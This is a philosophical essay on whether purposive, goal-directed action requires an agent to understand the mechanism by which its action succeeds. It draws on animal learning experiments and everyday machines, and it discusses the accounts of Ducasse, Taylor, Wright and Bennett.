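# Whether purposive action requires understanding how it succeeds

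## Purpose, learned action and four things an agent may know

Purposive action, also called goal-directed action, is behaviour that an agent performs because of its relation to an outcome the agent wants. A person who raises an arm to reach a book on a high shelf acts purposively, but someone whose arm rises in a muscle spasm does not. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses these two cases to separate action from things that merely happen to someone.

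Nobody doubts that adult humans act this way, but animals are a harder case. Since the 1890s psychologists have trained animals to work levers, latches and loops of string for food, and the animals often succeed without any sign of understanding how the apparatus works. Some keep performing the action after the experimenter has moved the apparatus. People operate machines they do not understand all the time, and they plainly do so for purposes, which is an objection to concluding that the animals' behaviour never had a purpose. How strong this objection is depends on what "understand" means, because the word covers several kinds of knowledge that an agent can have or lack separately.

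### Purposes and functions

A teleological explanation (from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal) accounts for behaviour by citing the goal for which it occurs. Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), identifies "in order to" and "for the sake of" as phrases that mark such explanations in ordinary speech. Both relate a means to an end. "She rang in order to bring someone to the door" explains the press of a doorbell teleologically, while "Her finger moved because muscles in her forearm contracted" can be true of the same press without mentioning a goal.

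Things without wants also have something that looks like a purpose. Hearts are for pumping blood, and knives are for cutting. Philosophers call this a function, and they disagree about what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) describes two theories. On one, a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. On the other, a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the whole, as the heart's pumping contributes to the delivery of oxygen. Neither theory requires the heart to want anything. With an artefact such as a knife, the wants belong to the maker or user.

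Okasha (2022) points out in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that we can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Behaviour can have both a function and a goal, and the two can differ. The philosopher Larry Wright gave the example of freshwater plankton that change their depth over a day. He took the goal to be steady light and the function to be a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely something such as escape from predators, but he still accepts the distinction, because the movement responds to light while natural selection favoured it for something that goes along with light.

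The lever in a psychologist's box shows the same gap. The experimenter installs it to get a response that is easy to count, but the rat, if it has any purpose in pressing, presses for food. So we can't infer the animal's purpose from the purpose of the apparatus.

Biologists also use "goal-directed" more widely. *Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) applies it to blood clotting, which involves no beliefs or desires, and cites an earlier review that found no consensus on what the term means in biology. Clotting is not purposive action in the sense used here, because platelets do not want any outcome. It is less clear where wanting begins. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Harry Frankfurt's example of a spider walking across a table. The spider directly controls its legs, and the movements have an aim for the spider, so they allow a modest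 kind of teleological explanation.

### Learning to work an apparatus

In instrumental learning, an outcome depends on what the animal does. Blaisdell's (2008) everyday examples include a rat that presses a lever and hurries to collect its food, and a child who lifts the lid off a cookie jar. Blaisdell credits the American psychologist Edward Thorndike with the first general theory of how such behaviour comes about.

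Thorndike shut a hungry cat in a puzzle box, a small barred box with food in view outside. The door opened when the cat worked a catch, for example by clawing at a wire loop or pushing down a lever. A cat new to the box clawed, bit and squeezed at everything within reach until it happened to hit the loop. Over further trials, it stopped making the useless movements. One cat took 160 seconds to escape on its first trial and 7 on its twenty-fourth. Another box had no catch for the cat to work. Thorndike let the cat out whenever it licked itself, and cats learned to start licking as soon as he put them in. Neither a cat nor a person could have worked out from inspecting the box why licking opened it.

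Thorndike proposed that the pleasure of success stamps in a connection between the sight of the box and the impulse to make the successful movement. On this view, the food affects later behavior by strengthening that connection, and the cat need not have the food in mind when it next claws at the loop.

Later psychologists mostly used the lever box, often called a Skinner box after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner. Pressing a lever delivers food, the animal can press again at once, and a counter records the presses. The philosopher von Glasersfeld (1990), in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, complains that this convenience gave experimenters tunnel vision, since the counter records a press in the same way whichever paw the rat uses. He adds an observation from Gerd Sommerhoff that once a rat has learned where the food is in a maze, it will swim there if the maze is flooded. The rat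 has therefore learned more than a fixed sequence of leg movements, but this doesn't show that it swims because it wants the food. The review *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013) warns that finding one's way may depend on special mechanisms of spatial cognition, or on simple attraction to places that signal food, neither of which involves knowing what one's action brings about.

By the same review's two criteria, instrumental behaviour is goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of the relation between the action and its consequences, and if the animal desires the outcome when it chooses. A habit, by contrast, is a learned response that a situation triggers regardless of the outcome's current value. According to *The Aristotelian conception of habit and its contribution to human neuroscience* (2014), the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, whose work did most to establish the modern contrast,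 directly opposes habits to teleological actions. A hungry rat pressing a lever looks much the same whether its behaviour is habitual or goal-directed, and it takes an experiment to tell which.

The term "instrumental action" can imply a purpose that "instrumental learning" does not. The glossary of the lecture course Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science defines an *instrumental action* as one that happens in order to bring about an outcome, though it notes that Dickinson's own definition avoids that phrase. "Instrumental learning", as defined above, means only that the outcome depends on the behaviour, which leaves open whether the animal acts for the sake of the outcome.

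### A visitor at a doorbell

Suppose a visitor presses a doorbell. There are at least four things she may know about what she is doing.

1. Pressing the button brings someone to the door.
2. It does so only under certain conditions: somebody is at home, the power is on, the button has not jammed.
3. Certain steps lie between the press and the sound. In the simple bell that the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *How Doorbells Work* illustrates, the press completes an electric circuit, the circuit powers an electromagnet, and the electromagnet makes a striker hit a bell.
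4. Each step works for a reason. Current needs an unbroken path, a coil that carries current acts as a magnet, and a magnet attracts iron.

Action-outcome knowledge is knowledge, in any form, that an action brings about an outcome. Knowing that pressing brings someone and knowing when it does are both knowledge of this kind. Knowing the steps and knowing why each one works are both mechanism knowledge.

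Knowledge of conditions must be distinguished carefully from knowledge of steps, because two people can know the same fact in different ways. A postman may have noticed that the bell at one house doesn't ring during a power cut. An electrician who has never visited the house can work this out from the circuit. The postman has learned from experience when pressing the bell works, which is action-outcome knowledge, though more detailed than a newcomer's, whereas the electrician's knowledge depends on knowing the steps.

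Mechanism knowledge does not guarantee action-outcome knowledge, either. An engineer who understands electromagnets may not know what pressing an unlabelled button in an unfamiliar building will do. A child who has watched other people ring the bell with it is better able to get someone to the door.

Knowledge of the steps does help an agent deal with failure. Lamorinda Weekly (2022), a local newspaper, advises readers with a dead doorbell to take the button off the wall and lay a screwdriver across the two bare wires behind it. If the bell rings, the button is at fault. If it stays silent, the next step is to join the wires and listen at the bell box, where a hum means that the transformer and wiring are good and the fault is in the box. Each test isolates one part of the chain. A visitor who knows only that pressing the button brings someone to the door can press again or knock.

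Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, draws a distinction that helps to clarify the two sorts of knowledge. A triggering cause is regularly followed by its effect, and a structuring cause is what made that trigger produce that effect. The visitor's press of the doorbell is a triggering cause of the ring, while the electrician's wiring of the house years earlier is a structuring cause. A person with action-outcome knowledge knows of a triggering cause that she can bring about, and may know nothing about the arrangement that makes it effective.

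A person can also know some parts of a mechanism and not others. Ringing a doorbell begins with nerves and muscles moving the finger, and hardly any visitor could say how they do it. After the bell sounds, a resident has to hear it and come to the door, and most people who could not describe an electromagnet know that part well. When we say someone doesn't know how a doorbell works, we usually mean the electrical steps between the press and the sound.

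### Two senses of "mechanism"

"Mechanism" here means the steps by which an action produces its outcome. Philosophers use the same word in an older dispute about whether behaviour that has physical causes can also have purposes. The biologist Ernst Mayr listed teleology's supposed incompatibility with mechanistic explanation as one of four reasons why it remains controversial in biology. Robert Boyle, the seventeenth-century chemist, had held that the two sorts of explanation are compatible, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also records. In the philosophy of action, Donald Davidson held that the belief and desire that form an agent's reason for acting also cause the action. Others reply that citing a goal gives a separate sort of explanation, which does not reduce to causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* covers both positions.

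All of that concerns what leads up to the press, whereas the question about understanding concerns how much the agent knows about what follows it. Answering one question does little to settle the other. If physical causes excluded purposes, even the electrician who understands every part of the bell would have no purpose in ringing it, because her arm moves by nerves and muscles like everyone else's. That view therefore can't distinguish her from the animal that doesn't understand its lever. If physical causes and purposes are compatible, it is still an open question whether an agent must know how a mechanism works to act for a purpose.

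### The fear of future causes

Mayr's list also includes the objection that did most to discredit the idea of purpose. The visitor rings so that someone will come, but if the coming explains the ringing, a later event seems to have caused an earlier one. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, whom von Glasersfeld quotes, called the belief that future events are "active agents in their own realization" a kind of superstition. Von Glasersfeld blames the behaviourists for rejecting intention and goal-directed behaviour along with that belief.

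A purpose can explain an action even when the action fails. If the visitor rings and nobody is at home, she still rang in order to bring someone to the door, but no one came, so no later arrival could have caused her to press the bell. Whatever makes the teleological explanation true must therefore be in place by the time she presses it. Tugby makes a parallel point about functions, that a knife can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything.

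Von Glasersfeld's account of purpose starts from Aristotle's man who walks for the sake of his health, whom he turns into a jogger. Jogging has led to better health in the past, or at least the jogger believes it has, and the jogger concludes by induction that jogging causes better health. Wanting better health now, the jogger recalls that connection and projects it forward, and this present representation causes the jogging. Every cause comes before its effect. Von Glasersfeld writes "re-presentation" with a hyphen because he means the replay of a past experience, not a picture that copies some original. His other example is a prisoner plotting an escape, whose vision of life outside is made of things he knows or dreams of and exists now, in the cell. Von Glasersfeld abandons the other meaning of "teleology", a final good that nobody has experienced and that draws the whole world towards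 it.

According to Okasha, Nagel granted that an agent's intention, unlike the goal itself, raises no problem about time. But he rejected intention as a general analysis of goal-directedness because biologists also attribute goals to organisms and processes that have no intentions. This is a fair objection to a theory of everything biologists call goal-directed, but a much weaker one to a theory of purposive action.

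An explanation of purposive action has to include what the agent wants. Skinner's slogan was that consequences shape and maintain behaviour. Von Glasersfeld observes that this has to mean *past* consequences, or it would be the objectionable kind of teleology, in which future events cause present behaviour. Even then, he says, the slogan doesn't explain why some consequences count as success. A toddler keeps away from a hot stove after one burn because they prefer not to be burned.

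However, von Glasersfeld does not clearly distinguish action guided by a represented goal from habit. Past consequences can explain both. They may have left the animal with a representation of the outcome, which now guides what it does, or they may have left only a readiness to respond to a certain situation, which is habit and is how Thorndike thought of his cats. Neither explanation needs a cause in the future. The argument therefore makes purposes scientifically respectable but cannot establish which animals have them.

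Von Glasersfeld's account bears on how much an agent must know. The jogger represents a link between jogging and health, but the account doesn't require the jogger to know what exercise does to the heart. Von Glasersfeld distinguishes finding a cause from having a model of how it produces its effect, and he treats the model as a further aim of science. In terms of the doorbell example, his answer to the fear of future causes uses action-outcome knowledge and no mechanism knowledge. This does not prove that purposive action never needs more, since he was answering a worry about time and calls his analysis deliberately simplified. He admits that it leaves out how living things reach goals when their past experience supplies no reliable method, which is where knowledge of the steps would be most likely to matter, if it matters at all.

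## The argument from people who operate machines they do not understand

A rat has learned to press a lever on the left wall of a box, and each press drops food into a tray. Overnight the experimenter moves the lever to the right wall. The next day the rat goes on doing what it learned to do. A sceptic may decide that the rat has no idea how the apparatus works, and that its pressing therefore never had a purpose. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

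1. An action has a purpose only if the agent grasps how it achieves the goal.
2. An animal that repeats the action after someone has moved the apparatus does not grasp how the action achieves the goal.
3. Therefore the animal's action had no purpose.

The reply is about people at vending machines. A customer who wants chocolate puts in a coin and presses a button. She couldn't say how the machine tells a coin from a washer, or what pushes the bar off its shelf, but she pressed the button in order to get chocolate. So:

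4. People who operate ordinary machines often do not grasp how their actions achieve their goals.
5. These people act for a purpose.
6. Therefore premise 1 is false.

Both arguments are valid, meaning that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Premise 1 covers every purposive action, so one customer is enough to refute it, provided that "grasp" means the same in premises 1 and 4.

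Premise 2 rests on failures that look striking in an animal that has been doing well. The Spectator (1909) described a rhesus monkey that turned a key fixed in a lock as readily as a man could, but when the experimenter laid the key on the floor, the monkey only played with it.

C. Lloyd Morgan's textbook *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* contains an early argument similar to the reply. We do not think a horse reasons when it learns to lift a latch, because it has merely found out how. A man who shows a child how pressing the latch at one point lifts it out of its catch at another does seem to reason. But a physicist might object that the man knows nothing about the latch unless he sees the principle of the lever in it, and a metaphysician might make a similar complaint about the physicist.

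This passage is about reasoning rather than purpose, but it raises a problem for premise 1. Each new critic sets a higher standard of understanding, but the man and all the critics can lift the latch in order to get through. A sceptic who makes understanding the test of purpose has to specify a level of understanding that the man reaches and the horse doesn't.

### Could the sceptic deny that the customer has a purpose?

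Many psychologists once would not have accepted Premise 5, though it looks undeniable. In *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, McDougall assumed that the purposive nature of human action was "no longer in dispute", but admitted that he was anticipating history a little. Fifteen years earlier, he wrote, American psychologists had almost without exception been blind to goal-seeking. *Instinct and Purpose* compares people to slot machines and treats learning to open a door as attaching a response to a stimulus that did not originally trigger it. A sceptic could build on this picture and say that the sight of the button triggers the customer's press and that her wish for chocolate plays no part.

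This saves premise 1 from the counterexample, but it also removes the sceptic's contrast between people and the rat, as does the view that physical causes exclude purposes.

The picture of people as responding machines doesn't strictly rule out purposes. Ducasse (1926), in *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology*, observed that behaviourists and their opponents usually agree about whether an agent has a certain belief and desire, but disagree about how to describe these states. Both sides would grant that a prospector who digs for gold wants gold and believes that digging will probably turn some up. According to Ducasse, he digs for a purpose whether we describe the belief and desire in terms of consciousness or nerve currents. The same is true of the customer.

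### Two things that "grasps how" can mean

The phrase "grasps how it achieves the goal" could refer to knowing that an action produces an outcome or to knowing the mechanism by which it does so. The customer has the first kind of knowledge but not the second.

The customer refutes premise 1 if it requires mechanism knowledge, but not if it requires action-outcome knowledge, because she knows that pressing the button brings chocolate. Premise 1 is also much more plausible on this weaker reading, since it is hard to see how someone could press a button in order to get chocolate without at least suspecting that pressing it might produce some.

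But premise 2 is harder to defend on the weaker reading. The sceptic now has to show that the rat doesn't connect pressing with food, and the rat's failure to allow for the lever's new position doesn't obviously show that. Much of the argument's appeal probably comes from readers accepting premise 1 in the weak sense and premise 2 in the strong one.

Some sceptics did use "understanding" in the weak sense, to mean action-outcome knowledge. Blaisdell reports that Thorndike, after watching cats learn to get out of his puzzle boxes, concluded that a cat did not understand the relationship between its behaviour and its escape. The example of the customer does not answer Thorndike, because she does understand the relationship between her press and the chocolate, and showing that he was wrong would require evidence about cats.

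An example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett shows why some version of the weak premise is hard to avoid. Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, offers to arrange for any animal to get anything it wants if and only if it lies down and stands up three times in quick succession. He can do this by deciding to reward that behaviour. No animal will go through the routine for the reward unless Bennett somehow informs it of the arrangement. A theory that explains behaviour by goals therefore has to say what information the animal has, as well as what would in fact get it the goal.

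Bennett's animal needs the information that the routine brings the reward. It does not need an explanation of why the routine does so, and the only explanation is that Bennett decided that it would.

### What the reply leaves unproved

The customer shows that the sceptic's argument fails, but its conclusion could still be true. Suppose someone argues that Sam, who is five foot eight, can't play basketball well because only people over six feet tall can. Any good short player refutes this argument, but Sam may still be unable to play well.

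Ducasse describes a water tank with a ball float. When someone draws water off, the float sinks and opens the intake pipe, and the tank refills to its old level. Neither the float nor most people who turn on a tap understand plumbing, yet only the person acts for a purpose. So we can't use ignorance of the mechanism to decide whether the rat is more like the person or the float.

By Ducasse's own test, an act is purposive if the agent believes it will lead to some result, wants that result, and acts because of that belief and desire together. He did not think squirrels storing nuts pass this test. He supposed that neither behaviourists nor their opponents would say a squirrel believes its store will keep it from starving next winter, or that it now wants not to starve then. A squirrel might still have some nearer purpose, such as getting a nut out of sight. But if Ducasse is right, the squirrel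 fails the test for next winter because it lacks a belief about the result of storing nuts, and teaching it how nuts nourish a body wouldn't help.

Someone who claims that the rat presses the lever for food therefore needs evidence that the rat connects pressing with food and wants the food. The case of the vending machine customer doesn't provide that evidence. It shows only that the rat's failure to understand how the lever works is not a reason to deny it a purpose. A sceptic can accept this and still look for other differences between the customer and the rat.

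### People could find out how the machine works

A defender of premise 1 can require less understanding. The customer may not know how the vending machine works, but she knows there is an explanation and could ask an engineer for it. The rat can't ask, and presumably doesn't know there is anything to explain.

However, being able to learn how the machine works is different from knowing how it works, and only what the customer already believes can explain why she presses the button now. If the manufacturer had gone bankrupt and burned the drawings, and opening the case would destroy its contents, she could no longer find out how the machine works. She would still press the button in order to get chocolate.

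That leaves only her belief that some mechanism exists. A three-year-old may not have even that belief. He may think chocolate just comes out when you press the button, without ever wondering what is inside, and he still presses it to get chocolate. Thorndike released cats from a box whenever they licked themselves. A person shut in a larger version might notice that licking her hand opens the door and imagine a hidden catch that responds to moisture. She would be wrong, since a man is watching her and opening the door himself. But she would still be licking her hand in order to get out, as she would if she had guessed right or had no theory at all.

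Being able to investigate helps an operator when the machine jams, as it does when a doorbell is dead. But this ability affects what she can do next, and she already had a purpose when she first pressed the button.

Showing that the rat fails to meet the weaker requirement also takes different evidence. If an action has a purpose only when the agent *could* find out how it works, the sceptic has to show that the rat couldn't find out. One night's change to the position of a lever is far too little evidence for that.

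### People rely on makers who understand

Perhaps the customer relies on the designer's understanding. Somebody designed the machine to exchange coins for chocolate, and she trusts that they knew what they were doing. On this view, premise 1 requires only that somebody understand the mechanism, not necessarily the person pressing the button.

But somebody also made the rat's lever, and the experimenter understands it at least as well as most vending companies understand their machines. If the maker's understanding is enough to meet the requirement, the rat meets it too. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, made a similar point in a draft lecture, *Intelligence and Responsibility* (1952). He said that a rat in a psychologist's box draws general conclusions about events that people have engineered. He didn't think this set the rat apart from us, because both rats and people have to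 learn about events they don't control.

The objector can answer that the customer knows about the makers and the rat doesn't. This would require every purposive agent to trust a maker, and much purposive action involves no maker. Ducasse's example of a purposive act is a boy who shakes an apple tree to bring down apples, and nobody designed the tree to drop fruit when shaken. Bakers added leaven to make bread rise for thousands of years before anyone knew that it contained living yeast, so they had no expert's understanding to rely on.

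Trust in makers helps explain why it is *reasonable* for the customer to expect chocolate from a machine she has never used. But people often act for a purpose on unreasonable expectations. Someone who puts coins into a cardboard vending machine on a film set is mistaken, but she is still doing it to get chocolate.

### People stop or search when the machine has gone

If the vending machine has disappeared from the corridor, the customer looks for it or gives up. The rat in the sceptic's story does neither, and this seems a more serious difference than the previous two.

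But the customer stops because she knows that pressing works only if there is a machine to press. She could have learned this from experience, as the postman learned about the doorbell and power cuts, so the difference isn't one of knowledge about the mechanism. A sceptic who relies on it has given up the original premise 1 and now requires fairly detailed action-outcome knowledge.

People also make the rat's mistake. Someone who has moved a bedside lamp may keep reaching for its old spot for days, and many people flick the light switch when they enter a room during a power cut. We attribute these slips to habit without concluding that the person never turned on the lamp in order to see. An action first performed for a purpose can become habitual with repetition, so even if the rat's persistence shows that its pressing is now a habit, the pressing may once have had a purpose.

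Bennett explains why inflexible behaviour is still evidence against a purpose. Suppose an animal makes a certain movement whenever it meets a certain smell. The smell usually means that a leopard is near, and the movement usually takes the animal out of the leopard's way. We could say that the animal moves in order to escape leopards, or just that the smell produces the movement. To decide, Bennett would vary the conditions so that the animal sometimes gets other evidence of a leopard and sometimes needs a different movement to escape. If it still gets away, a goal explains behaviour that the rule about smells and movements does not. If the simpler rule covers everything the animal does, Bennett thinks we should stop explaining its behaviour by a goal.

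Polanyi's lecture includes what looks like a much clearer case of purpose. A hunting peregrine falcon makes sham attacks on a flock of teal until it has separated one bird from the rest, but it goes straight for a mouse. It may first try to frighten a sick gull on the water into flight, and it picks the gull off the surface only if this fails. The falcon's movements vary a lot, but they all tend to lead to a meal.

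So a sceptic could argue that the rat shows no such flexibility, and that a rule linking a stimulus to a movement explains everything it does. This is a better argument than the one about understanding, and the example of the vending machine customer doesn't refute it. But one failure after the lever is moved isn't enough to establish it, because Bennett allows that the right behaviour may appear only after several trials from which the animal can learn about its new situation.

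### The animal may not know that the object matters

The customer also knows that the chocolate comes from the machine, so she knows which object to deal with even though she has no idea what happens inside it. The rat, however, may never have connected the lever with food. Perhaps it moves its paw in a certain corner and food turns up.

To assess this, we need to know what the rat did on the second day, because "it goes on doing what it learned to do" could describe two different rats. The follower crosses to the right wall and presses the lever there. The repeater goes back to the left wall and pushes its paw down where the lever used to be.

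Counting lever presses while ignoring how the animal moves, a practice Ayers (1984) also describes in *Psychological Behaviorism, Explanation and Action*, makes the two easy to confuse. A counter attached to the lever would show the follower carrying on and the repeater stopping. Someone who looked only for the old movement in the old place could report the opposite.

The follower may believe that pressing the lever brings food, wherever the lever is. If so, it is like a customer who finds that the vending machine has moved down the corridor. If the experimenter also cut a wire while moving the lever, the follower would press it and get nothing, which would suggest that it doesn't know about the wire. A customer who puts a coin into a broken vending machine doesn't know about the fault either, but she is still trying to get chocolate.

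But following the lever doesn't prove that the animal believes anything about food. The sight of the lever may simply make it approach and press. Moving the lever to the other wall doesn't remove this stimulus, so an animal with no purpose could follow it across the box.

The objection really concerns the repeater, since its behaviour takes no account of the lever. Even so, it may believe that pushing down *in this spot* brings food. That belief fitted all its experience until the experimenter intervened. The lever had always stood in the same place, so the rat could not discover whether the food depended on the lever or on the place.

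Polanyi describes a chicken in a similar position. An experimenter scatters grain over two adjoining strips of grey paper, with the grain glued to the darker strip and loose on the lighter one, and the chicken learns to peck only from the lighter strip. The experimenter then replaces the darker strip with one that is paler than either. The chicken abandons the strip where it has been finding loose grain and pecks from the new one. It had learned to choose the lighter of the two strips, whereas the experimenter had a particular shade in mind, and both rules fitted the first arrangement.

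Polanyi says that an animal acting on a mistaken generalisation still acts rationally in view of its own premise. This gives only limited support to the view that the repeater acts for a purpose, because he counts an animal as having made a generalisation if it has formed a habit that *implies* one, and an animal could have such a habit without any thought of food. His lecture shows that one can act for a purpose while mistaken about what matters, but leaves open whether the chicken or the repeater acts for a purpose.

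People can also act for a purpose without knowing that an object matters to the action's success. Imagine a washroom where waving a hand beside the mirror starts the tap. The sensor is behind the tiles, and a woman who uses the washroom every day has never suspected that it exists. One night a plumber moves it to the other side of the mirror. The next morning she waves her hand in the old place and nothing happens. She waved in order to get water, just as she did when it worked, though she believed only that waving there would start the tap.

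The repeater might instead have no belief at all. On Thorndike's account of learning, the sight of the left wall would trigger the push, and food would matter only because it had strengthened that connection in the past.

How long the repeater keeps going would help show whether it believes that pushing brings food. If it pushes at the air twice and then looks around, it may be checking whether the old method still works, as people do with a dead light switch. Two hundred pushes with no food would be much harder to reconcile with that belief. But stopping early wouldn't prove that the rat had ever held it. Thorndike's cats also gave up their useless movements, and he explained this without assuming they had any idea what their movements achieved.

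The follower may therefore have no purpose, while the repeater may have one. Moving the lever can show whether an animal's behaviour depends on an object or on a place. To find out whether the animal acts to get food, an experimenter has to change how much it wants the food, or whether pressing still brings the food, and see whether the pressing changes.

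## What accounts of teleological explanation demand of the agent

Before looking for evidence that a rat presses a lever for food, we need to know what would make that true. Several philosophers have tried to state the conditions exactly, and they differ over how much the agent has to know. Charles Taylor and Larry Wright explain purposive behaviour by facts about what it achieves. Ducasse and Bennett include the agent's beliefs or information in their explanations.

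The moved lever is a hard case for accounts based on facts, because the facts may no longer match what the rat takes them to be. If the repeater is still pushing at the left wall to get food, the explanation can't be that pushing there gets food, because it no longer does.

### Actions that the goal requires

In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), a long criticism of behaviourist psychology, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor held that behaviour has a purpose when it occurs because the goal requires it. Suppose a rat is in a box where only pressing a lever releases food. If food is its goal in Taylor's sense, the rat presses the lever because that is required to get food, and it would have pulled a chain if the box had required that instead. Taylor thought that only evidence could show whether people and animals behave like this, and that the evidence so far had not settled the question.

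"Requires" is too strong as it stands. A visitor who wants someone to come to the door can ring or knock, so her goal doesn't require her to ring. Wright, who gave the example of plankton seeking steady light, started from Taylor's formula and revised it. As Koons (1998) states the account that Wright published in 1976, behaviour B occurs for the sake of a goal G just in case:

1. B tends to bring about G.
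2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

Snoring tends to wake other people in the room, but nobody snores because of that, so snoring is not for the sake of waking them. Koons attributes the same two conditions to Taylor, that the behavior tends to bring about the goal and that it occurs because of this tendency. This reading overlooks the difference between an action that the goal requires and one that merely brings it about.

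Neither formula mentions anything the agent knows, so the rat's lack of understanding seems not to matter. On the second day, though, food no longer requires a push at the left wall, and a push there no longer tends to bring any. Taken literally, then, both formulas imply that the rat that repeats the push isn't pushing for food. They also imply that the woman at the washroom mirror isn't waving to get water on the morning after the plumber's visit. She plainly is, so the formulas have left something out.

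A defender of Wright could say that "tends" describes a kind of behaviour, not each single act. Waving beside that mirror has nearly always produced water, and this morning is an exception. This reply explains the case of the woman, and perhaps that of the rat, but not cases where the method has never worked for anyone. Someone can bury a potato under a full moon in order to cure a wart, even though burying potatoes doesn't tend to cure warts.

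Reading "tends" in this way also makes it easier for habits to count as purposive. Suppose that after months of training, the sight of the lever triggers a press whether or not the rat wants food. Pressing still tends to bring food, and the rat presses because pressing tends to bring food, in the sense that it would never have acquired the habit otherwise. Both of Wright's conditions seem to hold, even if the rat is full and doesn't want another pellet. On Wright's formula, that rat would be pressing for the sake of food, though not because it wants food.

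Wright could insist that the press must occur because pressing brings food *now*, not because it did so during training. But then we need to know how the present fact affects the rat. The wire between the lever and the food dispenser doesn't act on the rat's muscles, so it is hard to see how the fact that pressing works could affect what the rat does today, except through something the rat has picked up about it.

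B. F. Skinner would have counted behaviour that depends only on its past results as purposive, since he claimed that "operant behavior is essentially the field of purpose". Operant behaviour, such as lever pressing, becomes more or less frequent according to its consequences. Skinner contrasted it with respondent behaviour, which a stimulus elicits, as when food on a dog's tongue makes the dog salivate. Ringen, in *Explanation, Teleology, and Operant Behaviorism* (1976), argues that Taylor's analysis lends "fairly restricted" support to Skinner's claim and clarifies the difference between operant and respondent behaviour.

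Skinner's view that operant behaviour is the field of purpose has some support. A dog salivates when food touches its tongue whether or not salivating gets it anything, whereas the rat learned to press the lever because of what pressing got it. Explaining the rat's behaviour therefore involves a relation between behaviour and result, as Taylor's formula does. Taylor regarded behaviourist research programmes as sharing a "mechanistic" orientation, and Ringen thinks Taylor's own analysis undercuts this. But none of this shows that the rat wants the food when it presses. A habit acquired through reward is also operant behaviour, so Skinner's field of purpose is wider than purposive action.

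### A dependence that the agent believes in

Almost forty years before Taylor's book, Ducasse had denied that an act is purposive just because some result depends on it. When an animal drinks a lot of water, its body keeps the proportion of salts in its blood steady, and some writers took this process to be purposive because the animal will sicken or die if it fails. Ducasse compared them to a pious man who saw God's mercy in the fact that all the soldiers in a hospital ward had wounds only in non-vital organs. The soldiers with wounds in vital organs had presumably died.

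He also had a logical argument. A plant will live only if moisture is present. This law can't explain why moisture *is* present, because it makes the plant's life depend on the moisture and doesn't make the moisture depend on anything. If somebody watered the plant, we can explain the moisture by saying that this person wanted the plant to live and believed its life depended on moisture. The dependence is now part of the explanation, but only as something the person believes. The explanation would work just as well if the belief were false, for example if the plant were a cactus about to die from too much water.

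This is the reasoning behind Ducasse's test, on which an agent acts for a purpose if a belief about the result and a desire for it together cause the act. The belief is in a law, for example that if X occurs, Y occurs. The test covers mistaken agents as it stands. The woman in the washroom believes that waving brings water, and the believer in potatoes has a similar belief about warts. If the repeater believes that pushing down at the left wall brings food, wants food, and pushes because of both, it is pushing in order to get food. The experimenter's work overnight has made its belief false, but the push has the same explanation as the day before.

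Ducasse can exclude habits because he requires the belief and desire to *cause* the act. A hungry rat that believes pressing brings food might knock the lever while scratching itself. It has the right belief and desire, but they don't cause the press. The same could be true of a rat that presses out of habit. It may want food and know that pressing brings it, while the sight of the lever alone makes it press.

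Ducasse requires the agent to believe in a law that connects the act with the result. The belief can be false, and the agent needs no belief about why the two are connected. Belief in a *law* may still sound like a lot to expect of a rat, because it suggests that the rat has a general view about lever presses and pellets, when it may only have an expectation about the lever in front of it.

### Information about this occasion

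Bennett builds on Taylor and starts with a particular occasion. An animal has what he calls an instrumental property when its situation and construction are such that, if it soon does A, it will shortly afterwards become G. He abbreviates this to "the animal is A/G". A leopard below a tree with a carcass in it might be climbing/eating, and one close to an antelope might be killing/eating. If eating is an animal's goal, it will dependably climb when it is climbing/eating and kill when it is killing/eating.

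No real animal does whatever would get it what it wants, as Bennett shows with his offer to reward anyone who lies down and stands up three times. His formula therefore concerns animals that have *information* that they are A/G. In *Linguistic Behaviour* (1976) he introduced the word "registration" for having such information and argued that belief is a species of it. The difference between a belief and a simpler registration is a matter of degree, and he admits that he probably didn't describe it correctly, though he doesn't think this matters much. An animal too simple for beliefs might still register that it is A/G and do A for that reason.

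An animal can register this property without knowing about the mechanism. The definition mentions the animal's situation and construction, but it requires only that they be *such that* doing A will lead to G, without specifying what they are. A cook can know that sugar is the sort of stuff that dissolves in tea without knowing anything about its molecules. In the same way, a rat can register that pressing will get it food without registering the wire.

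The mistaken rat causes a small difficulty about wording, because strictly speaking nobody can have the information that something is so when it isn't, and the repeater is no longer pushing/eating. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, avoids this problem by saying that an animal has G as its goal if it is in a condition in which it always does whatever it *thinks* will achieve G. He calls this vastly too simple, but it covers error. Taylor can deal with error in much the same way, by considering what the goal requires in the situation as the agent sees it. But then his explanation includes the agent's view of what would work, and no longer mentions only facts.

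In *How to read minds in behavior* (1991), Bennett also argues that an agent need not understand why its action works. In his example, an animal gives a call and its companions hide under bushes. Someone might argue that if the animal thinks the call will make them hide, it must have some belief about why, probably that the call makes them think a predator is near. Bennett finds it absurd to assume that the animal must have any belief about why the call works. For centuries, he says, people have accepted most of their beliefs about means and ends just because experience confirmed them, without grasping why they were true. He sees no reason why other animals can't do the same.

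Bennett's point is similar to the argument about vending machines, but it concerns belief rather than purpose. Someone who accepts Ducasse's conditions might still argue that purpose indirectly requires knowing the mechanism, because one can't believe that an action works without believing something about how it works. Bennett's point rules out this argument.

### Could we excuse any mistake by inventing a belief?

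Accounts based on belief deal with the repeater with suspicious ease. The rat pushes at nothing, and we say that it must think pushing there brings food. In the same way, we can invent a belief and a desire that would have led to any movement. Bennett describes an animal that climbs a tree. Perhaps it wanted to get warm and thought there was a fire up there, or it wanted food and thought the treetop was edible. Such explanations don't let us predict what the animal will do next, and Bennett regards them as worthless.

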